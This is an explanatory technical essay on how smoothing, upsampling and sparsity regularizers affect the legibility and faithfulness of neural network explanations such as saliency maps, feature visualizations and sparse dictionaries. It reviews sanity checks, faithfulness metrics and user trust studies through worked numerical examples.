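# Smoothing, Upsampling and Sparsity in Neural Network Explanations: Legibility and Faithfulness

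## What a regularizer does to an explanation

A neural network turns an input into an output using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a particular output directly from them. Researchers therefore construct explanations, which are simpler objects, such as a heat map over an image or a list of concepts, that should describe what the network does. Many of their methods include a *regularizer*, a penalty, constraint or filter that favours some explanations over others for reasons other than fit to the model. Some regularizers smooth a heat map or confine it to a few regions, while others make a computer-generated image look more like a photograph. Each expresses a *prior*, an assumption about what explanations should look like. Smooth or sparse explanations are usually easier to read, but whether they also describe the network more accurately depends on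 whether the prior holds for that network. This is hard to check because people ask for an explanation when they do not already know how the network works.

### Three kinds of explanation

A *saliency map* gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used one to investigate why ResNet50, a popular image classifier, reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. They ran the network on many randomly masked copies of the photograph and averaged the masks, weighting each by the network's score for "cow". The map's highest scores were on the one black sheep. The network had recognized only the white sheep as sheep, possibly because black sheep were scarce in its training data.

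A *feature visualization* is an image optimized to strongly activate a chosen part of a network, often a single *unit* (a neuron or channel). The optimization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's response. *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) shows an image for one unit of the classifier GoogLeNet that resembles the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the optimization had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with roughly the same colour and texture as the fur.

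A *sparse dictionary* is a learned set of directions. Adding up a few of them approximates any activation of the model, which is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Each entry, or *latent*, has a direction and a rule for when it is active. Anthropic found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up steered the model's answers towards the bridge. Anthropic also reported that the latent responds to discussions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Naming the latent after the bridge is a simplification, however. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, most of the latent's activations are unrelated to the bridge.

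### Fit plus a weighted penalty

These explanations look very different, but researchers often obtain them by solving a problem of the same form:

minimize (misfit to the model) + λ × (penalty)

The weight λ sets how much loss of fit is accepted for a given reduction in the penalty. At λ = 0, only fit counts. As λ grows without limit, the choice narrows to the explanations with the lowest possible penalty, and fit to the model only decides among those.

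Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, applied this form to explanations in general, which they defined as rules that predict how a model responds to some range of inputs. Misfit is the rule's prediction error. The penalty is meant to keep the rule accurate on inputs beyond those the researcher sampled, and also to make it simple, which they hoped would make it easier for readers to interpret. Because one term serves both purposes, a value of λ that suits one may not suit the other.

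Many explanation methods combine a fit term with a penalty. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. It minimizes weighted squared error plus a complexity penalty, as described in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) learns a *mask*, a grid of values between 0 and 1 that says which parts of an image to keep, by minimizing the change in the network's output plus a penalty on the mask's budget. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the small networks usually used to learn sparse dictionaries. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives their basic loss as squared reconstruction error plus λ times the summed size of the latents' activations. Feature visualization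 instead maximizes its fit term, a unit's activation, while penalizing properties such as roughness.

Two penalties are common. The *L1 penalty* is the sum of the absolute values in an explanation, so it grows as more of the explanation is switched on. *Total variation* (TV) is the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring values, which in an image lie along both rows and columns. For example, in a row of six pixels, the masks 1,0,1,0,1,0 and 1,1,1,0,0,0 both keep three pixels and have an L1 penalty of 3. The first changes value at every step and has a TV of 5, while the second changes once and has a TV of 1. A mask that keeps every pixel and one that keeps none both have a TV of 0, although their L1 penalties differ.

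The weight λ sets how much evidence is needed to override the prior. With λ = 0.1 on TV, the striped mask's penalty is 0.4 higher than the solid one's. If misfit is the drop in the network's probability for a class, the striped mask is chosen only if it preserves that probability better by more than 0.4. If the network did depend on alternate pixels, but the striped mask's advantage were slightly less than 0.4, the explanation would still be the solid mask.

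An explanation depends on assumptions even when λ is zero. Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature-attribution method requires them, for example about what an "absent" pixel looks like and which altered inputs count as nearby. A regularizer adds another assumption to these.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and legibility

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this contrast for language models, complained that many authors blur it, and listed readability as a separate quality. *Legibility*, the corresponding term here, is how easily a person can take an explanation in. A heat map with three crisp blobs is legible even to a reader who finds it unconvincing.

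Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which explanations help users without being faithful. A system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the highlighted words more than the highlighted punctuation, so they accept right answers more often and perform better at their task, even though the highlights never describe what the model did. They therefore rule out human ratings as a measure of faithfulness, since people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

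Regularizers affect plausibility. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a review of methods that explain by deleting inputs, calls Fong and Vedaldi's optimization tricks, including total variation (TV), "key to providing visually compelling explanations", which describes their effect on the viewer.

Faithfulness is harder to define, even for a saliency map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a map to show all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Accepted measures can also disagree. Suppose a model gives a film review containing "superb", "excellent" and "truly" a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability is still 0.9 with "truly" and only one of the adjectives, 0.8 with one or both adjectives but no "truly", and 0.1 with "truly" alone. Now compare "superb" and "truly" as one-word explanations. Keeping only "superb" lowers the probability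 by 0.1, and keeping only "truly" lowers it by 0.8, so "superb" scores better on *sufficiency*. Deleting "superb" leaves the probability unchanged because "excellent" is still there, while deleting "truly" lowers it by 0.1, so "truly" scores better on *comprehensiveness*. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. In their view, the general requirement of faithfulness leaves choices open, and whoever runs the evaluation has to justify those choices for the use at hand. A claim that a regularizer "improves faithfulness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

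### Insertion and deletion tests

The most common automatic measures for saliency maps come from Petsiuk and colleagues. In a *deletion test*, the experimenter removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and records the network's probability for the class after each step. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. An *insertion test* starts from an image with everything removed and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly and the area large. Both tests need a rule for what replaces a removed pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues pointed out that pasting pixels onto a plain canvas can create new evidence. For example, if the pasted region is oval, the classifier may detect a balloon. They therefore inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because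 a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still follows that convention. More generally, *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) observes that the positions of the greyed-out pixels can themselves carry a signal to the network. Smoothing a mask changes those positions, so it can change a test score for reasons that have little to do with which pixels mattered.

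### Averaging neighbouring pairs

A map with four entries shows when a smoothing filter makes an explanation more accurate. Suppose the true scores, the ones a method would return with unlimited computation, are 1, 1, 0, 0, and a quick estimate adds errors of +0.4, −0.4, +0.3 and −0.3. The filter replaces the first two entries with their average and does the same with the last two. The errors in each pair cancel, so the filter recovers the true scores exactly. If the true scores are instead 1, 0, 1, 0, the same errors still cancel, but the filter returns 0.5 for every entry, which is further from the true score than the unfiltered estimate was.

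| True map | Estimate | After averaging pairs | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.4, 0.6, 0.3, −0.3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.4, −0.4, 1.3, −0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The filter cancels the errors in both cases. With the striped map it also cancels the pattern, and the total error doubles. This loss can't be detected from the averaged output alone, because a row of four 0.5s could equally have come from a true map of 0, 1, 0, 1 or from a flat one.

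Real errors do not cancel so neatly, but averaging can still reduce them. Suppose each entry carries an independent error with mean zero and variance σ², and the true scores of a pair are *a* and *b*. Without the filter, the expected squared error of the pair is 2σ². Averaging cuts that to σ² but adds (*a* − *b*)²/2 by removing the difference between the scores. The filter therefore reduces the expected error only when (*a* − *b*)² is less than 2σ², which is impossible without noise. So the prior only has to be right to within the noise. For neighbours whose scores differ by 1, σ would have to exceed about 0.71, and an estimate that noisy is close to useless.

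A penalty has the same effect, but gradually. If we minimize the squared error plus λ times the squared difference between the two entries, their average stays the same and their difference is divided by 1 + 2λ. As λ grows, the result approaches pair-averaging.

### Three effects

In the example with the solid map, a regularizer removes error in the estimate. This is possible only if the estimate has error, as it does in RISE. Sarpong and Commey describe the RISE map as a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over a finite number of random masks, so its scores scatter around the values that unlimited masks would give. A filter can reduce this scatter, and so can more masks, which require no prior. Adding masks also provides a rough check, since detail that persists as their number grows is not sampling error. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, and it is harder to say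 what that average estimates.

A regularizer can also change what an explanation measures. The four 0.5s are wrong as scores for single entries but exactly right as average scores for pairs. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, makes a similar change by drawing each random mask on a coarse grid and enlarging it by interpolation. It does so partly because masking pixels independently can make the network's confidence vary sharply, and partly because there are far too many such masks to sample. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, whereas a seven-by-seven grid has 49 cells. The estimate converges much sooner with the coarse grid, but it measures the importance of patches, so the smooth map is not a pixel-by-pixel account.

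Fong and Vedaldi found that searching for small deletions that lower a class score was prone to artefacts. In one photograph the optimizer drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. They granted that such artefacts explain part of the network's behaviour, but they wanted to know how it behaves under normal conditions, so they used TV and a low-resolution mask to keep the search near natural changes. Gupta and colleagues object that what a person sees as an artefact may matter to the network's decision. Both positions are defensible. The smooth mask is more useful for learning how a classifier treats ordinary photographs, but it hides the artefacts that someone worried about deliberate manipulation would need to see.

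Finally, a regularizer can *add content that did not come from the model*. Suppose the prior allows only two maps, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, and the true map is 1, 0, 0, 0. With the same errors as before, the estimate is 1.4, −0.4, 0.3, −0.3, and the nearer of the two allowed maps is 1, 1, 0, 0. Its second entry is 1, although the true score is 0 and the measured score was −0.4. Learned image priors carry this risk on a larger scale. *Feature Visualization* notes that optimizing through a model of real photographs gives the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the prior.

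Which of these effects dominates depends on the network, yet researchers often justify a prior by pointing to the data. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants, using a mask with a TV penalty and a cap on its size. Sunger and colleagues justify these constraints on the grounds that the retinal images are mostly black and the regions that matter are continuous stretches of blood vessel, but the classifier may or may not have learned this structure. They also ran insertion and deletion tests and checked that the map changes when the model does, and those results bear on faithfulness. Their finding that the mask selects wide and twisted vessels, the signs clinicians look for, is weaker evidence, because if the classifier relied on something else, a faithful map would have to show that instead.

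## Why smooth and natural-looking explanations persuade people

A heat map that highlights wide and twisted blood vessels will convince many eye doctors, because they look for the same signs. Yet a map can match their expectations without containing any information about the classifier, for example by simply tracing outlines in the image. People recognize a bird largely by its shape, so a map of the bird's edges seems to explain the answer "bird", whatever the network relied on. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that images in ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, tend to show a single centred object. A smooth blob in the middle of the frame will usually cover that object, so it can look right too.

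People also rate text explanations higher when they match their own view. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants rated human highlights higher than highlights from integrated gradients, a method that computes scores from the model, but only when the model's answer was correct. The human highlights record a person's reasons, so they contain no information about the model. The paper suggests that participants compared the highlights with the words they expected to see, and calls this "explanation confirmation bias".

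### Scrambling the weights

In 2018 researchers still often judged saliency methods by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so if random weights produce the same map as trained ones, the map cannot describe what the network learned.

They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. They then worked down towards the input, randomizing more layers at each step until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others. The networks included Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 stages, and small networks that classify handwritten digits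 and pictures of clothing.

Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. The plain gradient measures how much the class score responds to a small change in each pixel, while Grad-CAM builds a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters over its input). Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient known for its crisp pictures, gave nearly the same map throughout, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. In one example, the network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and the guided backpropagation maps from trained and fully random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

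Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the input, and its maps still showed the shape of a bird after several stages of scrambling the network. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random. A viewer who saw only the strength of each score could have mistaken the scrambled network's map for a real one.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of them. These networks could not have learned what a zero looks like, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence.

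"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an *edge detector*, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. The output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. This can happen even in a very simple network that applies one three-by-three filter across the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby responses were positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient there is constant, but it changes at an edge, so the map shows a line there even if the filter is random.

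### How guided backpropagation redraws its input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained mathematically why guided backpropagation produces crisp pictures. The networks they studied use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. An ordinary gradient travels back from the class score to the pixels through the active units. Guided backpropagation does the same, but it also sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU, which removes much of the speckle. They proved that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the resulting map is also an approximate copy of the input.

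A patch of two pixels, with values (1, 0), illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A filter's response is the sum of its entries multiplied by the pixels, so only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively. Suppose the network contains each filter twice, with one copy raising the class score and the other lowering it by the same amount. The copies cancel in the ordinary gradient, leaving (0, 0). Guided backpropagation discards the copies that lower the score and adds the others, giving (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the original patch at twice the brightness. For a patch of (0, 1), the same steps give (0, 2).

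With random weights, the copies of the filters in the ordinary gradient cancel only partly, leaving noise. In guided backpropagation, every remaining filter has a positive dot product with the patch, so their sum points towards the patch whichever class the user asks about. Small filters also help, because a small patch takes fewer filters to reproduce. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

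After training, guided backpropagation copies only part of the input image. In VGG-16, a trained image classifier, the early filters respond mainly to edges, so plain areas drop out and the object stands out more clearly. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby" (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. Randomizing the final layers also had little effect on the guided backpropagation map, but randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred it. Guided backpropagation therefore reveals something about which patterns the early layers let through, but very little about why the network chose one class over another.

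### Objections to the test

Some early results depended on how the experimenters compared maps. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods...* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to a preliminary version of the work, re-examined integrated gradients on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in these images are black, and with a black reference image the method always gives black pixels a score of zero. Two maps therefore agree on most pixels whatever the network's weights are. The original comparison also ignored the signs of the scores. The correlation between the trained and random networks' maps fell to zero when signs were included. When signs were ignored but black pixels were excluded, it levelled off at about 0.4, roughly what multiplying the image by random numbers would give.

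This is a better defense of the scores than of the picture. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, where a viewer sees it. They also found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

The task also matters, because if a digit is the only thing in an image, a correct map and a map from an untrained network may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the two should differ. In one, they joined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to identify only the object from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves for an untrained one. This shows that the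 method's maps can depend on learned weights. It is consistent with the work of Nie and colleagues, since training may have caused the earlier layers to filter out the irrelevant half.

For anyone judging a smooth map, the most serious objection to the original test is that it can reward noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that unrelated noise gets nearly the best possible score on structural similarity, one of the test's measures. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights. Smooth maps are at a disadvantage on this measure. In the original study, maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation changed the least, although Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing.

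In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the input before comparing the original and randomized networks. Averaging made gradient-based maps from the two networks look much more similar. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, so noise accounts for some, but not most, of the differences between methods.

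Binder and colleagues also argued that an accurate map should sometimes stay much the same when the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever random layers sit above them. Some networks also have connections that bypass a randomized layer, so their outputs change less than one might expect. In tests that covered image regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient did, despite its poor score on the randomization test. Such removal tests have their own biases, but the disagreement makes it hard to rank methods' faithfulness by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomization test only to check whether randomization has any effect.

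*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the randomization test to a crop-disease classifier, using 40 images of apple crops. After the final classifying layer was randomized, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals, and SmoothGrad maps had a correlation of 0.75. The SmoothGrad correlation was 0.81 when the last feature block was randomized too, and fell to 0.32 only when earlier blocks were also randomized. *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of the SmoothGrad map. The later fall complicates that conclusion because it shows that the map did depend on trained weights in the earlier blocks. SmoothGrad's averaging also removes noise that would have lowered the correlation.

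A map that stays the same when every weight is randomized can't show what the network learned. A large change doesn't prove that the map is faithful, so Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. Researchers run a related check on sparse dictionaries by training them on models with random weights.

### Trust in the map and trust in the answer

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three versions of a classifier. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. The third had adversarial training and a blurring filter inside the network. The students did not know which version had produced each map.

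| Version of the classifier | Trust in the classification (1–5) | Chosen as most comprehensible | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.02 | 15% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 3.08 | 27% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.14 | 58% | 80.8% |

Students called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and said that a smoothed map "better matches the object". They also reported more trust in the classifications of the two networks that made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary photographs. That trust is not necessarily misplaced, since both networks resist attacks far better and the students were judging single images. But the students could not judge a network's accuracy from how tidy its maps were. The ratings also can't show that smoothing made the explanations more faithful, because the filter changed the network itself, so each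 map described a different network. Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by removing pixels and found that smoothing roughly preserved it.

People can also believe a wrong prediction when it comes with a map. In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw a classifier's prediction with an explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps on photographs of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. The maps gave them little help in spotting errors, especially with the birds. These results are not evidence against Grad-CAM's faithfulness. If a network confuses two similar species by looking at the wing, a faithful map will highlight the wing, and the viewer may well find that reasonable.

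*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) comes closer to testing whether people notice unfaithfulness, because it included deliberately bad maps. Participants guessed people's ages from photographs with the help of a model. They rated good explanations 5.37 out of 7, spurious ones 5.05 and random ones 4.71. Most called the explanations reasonable even when the highlights were obviously not on the face. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust, measured by how close participants' guesses came to the model's. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that random maps moved guesses almost a year and a half further from the model's.

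Experts do not automatically believe heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which the diagnostic accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and only to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% got worse. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated saliency maps the least effective explanation overall. One complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". Another objected that the map highlighted the most obvious anatomical boundaries and neglected the more dangerous areas beside them. The map may have been at fault, or it may have accurately shown that the model relied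 on the wrong areas.

Heat maps can also reduce misplaced trust. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which junior radiologists showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's mistakes, in 41.7% of manipulated cases without heat maps and 20.0% with them. A systematic review of 68 user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, found that saliency maps sometimes improve performance but often have no effect or make it worse. They helped less often with tasks about the image than with tasks about the AI.

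### The value of a readable map

Legibility still matters, because an accurate map explains nothing if nobody can read it. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the list of weights. This gradient describes the classifier exactly, but it contains at least one number for every pixel and may look like static when shown as a picture. If smoothing lets a reader see that the classifier relied on the lower left of the image, the reader loses detail but learns something true, provided that the smoothing did not create the pattern. Ratings of trust or clarity cannot establish whether it did. Asking people to predict a unit's response or a model's output is more informative, because their predictions can be wrong.

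## Averaging and filtering gradients

A plain gradient map of a photograph usually looks like static, with high and low scores side by side and the object barely visible. SmoothGrad, the best-known remedy, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the photograph, which makes the map look much cleaner. Other methods compute one gradient and filter out its *high-frequency detail*, the variation between nearby pixels. Both approaches make the map more legible, but they make it more accurate only if the variation they remove was an error. If the network responds very differently to neighbouring pixels, that variation is part of a correct description.

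### What SmoothGrad computes

The user chooses a noise width σ and a number of copies N. For each copy, the program adds a random number to every pixel value, drawing it from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It then computes the gradient of the class score f at the noisy image. The finished map is the average of the N gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) × [∇f(x + ε₁) + ∇f(x + ε₂) + … + ∇f(x + ε_N)]

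Here x is the original image and each ε is one pattern of noise. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, used the common settings of 50 copies and a σ of 0.2 times the range of pixel values. In their example with VGG-16, the map stabilized at around 50 to 70 copies but was still grainy.

Since more copies stop helping, it matters what the average converges to. As N grows, it approaches the expected gradient, in which the Gaussian density p weights each noise pattern by how likely it is. Moving x slightly moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the average of the slopes equals the slope of the average:

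∫ ∇f(x + ε) p(ε) dε = ∇ ∫ f(x + ε) p(ε) dε = ∇(f ∗ p)(x)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here replaces each image's score with a weighted average of the scores of the images around it. (Adding noise is equivalent to subtracting it because the Gaussian is symmetric.) Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state this as a general result in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the exact gradient of f ∗ p, a *surrogate*, or smoother function that stands in for the original model.

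SmoothGrad averages each pixel's score across noisy copies of the image, while blurring the finished map would mix in the scores of neighbouring pixels. For example, a linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so SmoothGrad returns its raw gradient map unchanged at any noise width, even if that map is speckled.

A SmoothGrad map can also be described without gradients, as the slopes of the best linear fit to the model over a region whose size is set by σ. This follows from a proof by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same map as the number of noisy copies grows. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that uses least squares to fit a linear function of the pixel values to the model's outputs on those copies. In the limit, each pixel's coefficient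 is the covariance between that pixel and the output, divided by σ². SmoothGrad needed fewer copies than C-LIME to approach this limit in the paper's experiments.

### One input and two slopes

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. Its slope is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which is 6 at x = 0. Averaging with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ leaves the line unchanged and multiplies the ripple by e^(−1250σ²). With σ = 0.1, that factor is about four millionths, so the smoothed slope is almost exactly 1.

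| Step from x = 0 | True change in f | Predicted by the raw slope | Predicted by the smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | 3 | 0.5 |

The raw slope is correct for f, and the smoothed slope is correct for f ∗ p. For predicting changes in f, the raw slope is more accurate for steps up to about 0.038, and the smoothed slope is more accurate for larger steps. Intermediate noise widths work well for steps of intermediate size. For example, a step of 0.03 changes f by 0.13. Averaging with σ = 0.02 gives a slope of about 4.0, which predicts a change of 0.12, while the raw slope predicts 0.18 and the smoothed slope of 1 predicts 0.03.

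The example also shows the difference between sampling error and the ripple, both of which people often call "noise". With σ = 0.1, the gradients of individual copies range from −4 to 6, and an average over 50 copies has a standard error of 0.5. Averaging more copies reduces that error but cannot recover the slope of 6, because the function that SmoothGrad explains has no ripple.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved a general version of this point in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They treat an explanation as a simple function that approximates the model over some neighbourhood of the input. However well the function does there, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any function of the same simple kind could achieve over all inputs. So no explanation of a complicated model is best until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

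They illustrated the theorem with a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. For each explanation, they altered the features it ranked as least important and checked how little the prediction changed. Which methods looked most faithful depended on the type of alteration. SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added to the features, while LIME, integrated gradients and occlusion (which blanks out one feature at a time) did best when the features were set to zero.

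Zhou and colleagues applied SmoothGrad's usual noise width to 1,000 ImageNet images and found that 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, darker than black or brighter than white. SmoothGrad's average therefore includes the network's responses to images that no camera could produce. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, adds less noise to pixels whose values are close to the limits. This keeps most values valid, but a pixel that is already fully black or white gets no noise, so the scores within a single map are based on different amounts of noise.

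A smoothed gradient has the practical advantage of changing slowly from one image to the next. In the example, moving x from 0 to 0.063 takes the raw slope from 6 to −4, while the smoothed slope stays at 1. An attacker can exploit such jumps in the raw gradient by altering an image imperceptibly so that its map changes but its classification does not. Wang and colleagues proved that if the model's output never exceeds F in absolute value, a small change to the image can alter the SmoothGrad map by at most 2F/σ² times the size of that change. This bound falls towards zero as σ grows, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, because a map that was the same for every image would also satisfy it.

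### Checkerboards in the gradient

Some of the grain has a regular pattern that comes from particular layers. Many convolutional layers shrink an image by moving their filters two pixels at a time, a *stride* of 2. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example with a two-by-two filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and, at the bottom right, −1. At stride 2 the filter's positions do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. If the output is the sum of all the responses, the gradient is −1 at the bottom-right pixel of every block and 1 everywhere else, which makes a grid of dots even when the image is blank. At stride 1 the positions overlap, so every pixel away from the border is multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and its gradient is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

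The dots are correct, even though they look like a defect. Increasing a bottom-right pixel by 1 lowers this output by 1, and increasing any other pixel by 1 raises the output by 1. Because the layer is linear, these rates hold for steps of any size.

Max-pooling, another way to shrink an image, keeps only the largest value in each block. If a block contains 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient is 1 for the largest value and 0 for the other three. Average-pooling, which outputs the mean, would give all four values a gradient of 0.25. The max-pooling gradient is accurate only for small changes. Raising the 0.8 by 0.3 makes it the new maximum and raises the output by 0.2, even though its gradient was 0.

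SmoothGrad's noise changes which value in a pooling block is largest, so averaging spreads the gradient over values that nearly tie. But the noise can't change the weights of a strided filter, so the dots caused by that filter remain.

### FORGrad: treating the grain as contamination

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, compared gradient-based maps with maps from methods such as RISE that use only the model's outputs. The gradient-based maps had much more high-frequency detail and mostly scored worse on insertion and deletion tests. Muzellec and colleagues concluded that this detail was contaminating the maps and built a filter, FORGrad, to remove it.

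Any map is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. FORGrad breaks the gradient into these waves, deletes those finer than a cut-off, and rebuilds the map from the rest. For a change to the image made up only of waves FORGrad kept, the filtered gradient predicts the same effect as the raw one, and for a change made up only of deleted waves, it predicts no effect.

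To check whether the deleted waves mattered, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict the model's output after a small change ε:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

They measured the error of this prediction with cut-offs from 224, which deletes nothing, down to 5, which leaves only very broad waves. As controls, they replaced the gradient with zeros, with its own values shuffled, and with random noise. On ResNet50, the filtered gradients gave errors close to those of the raw gradient, and all three controls gave larger errors. They repeated the test on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and on a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. There, zeros and shuffled values gave errors up to about ten times that of the most heavily filtered gradient. A further control, smooth blobs at random positions, gave at least twice the error of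 that filtered gradient, so smoothness alone did not produce the good predictions.

These results show that the broad waves contain much of what the gradient can predict about the changes tested. The implications for the fine waves depend on the pattern of those changes (ε), which Muzellec and colleagues did not specify. If ε consisted of broad waves, the filtered and raw gradients would predict equally well regardless of what the fine waves contained. The word "contamination" also overstates the result. If the fine waves had been misleading, deleting them should have clearly improved the predictions, but the errors stayed about the same.

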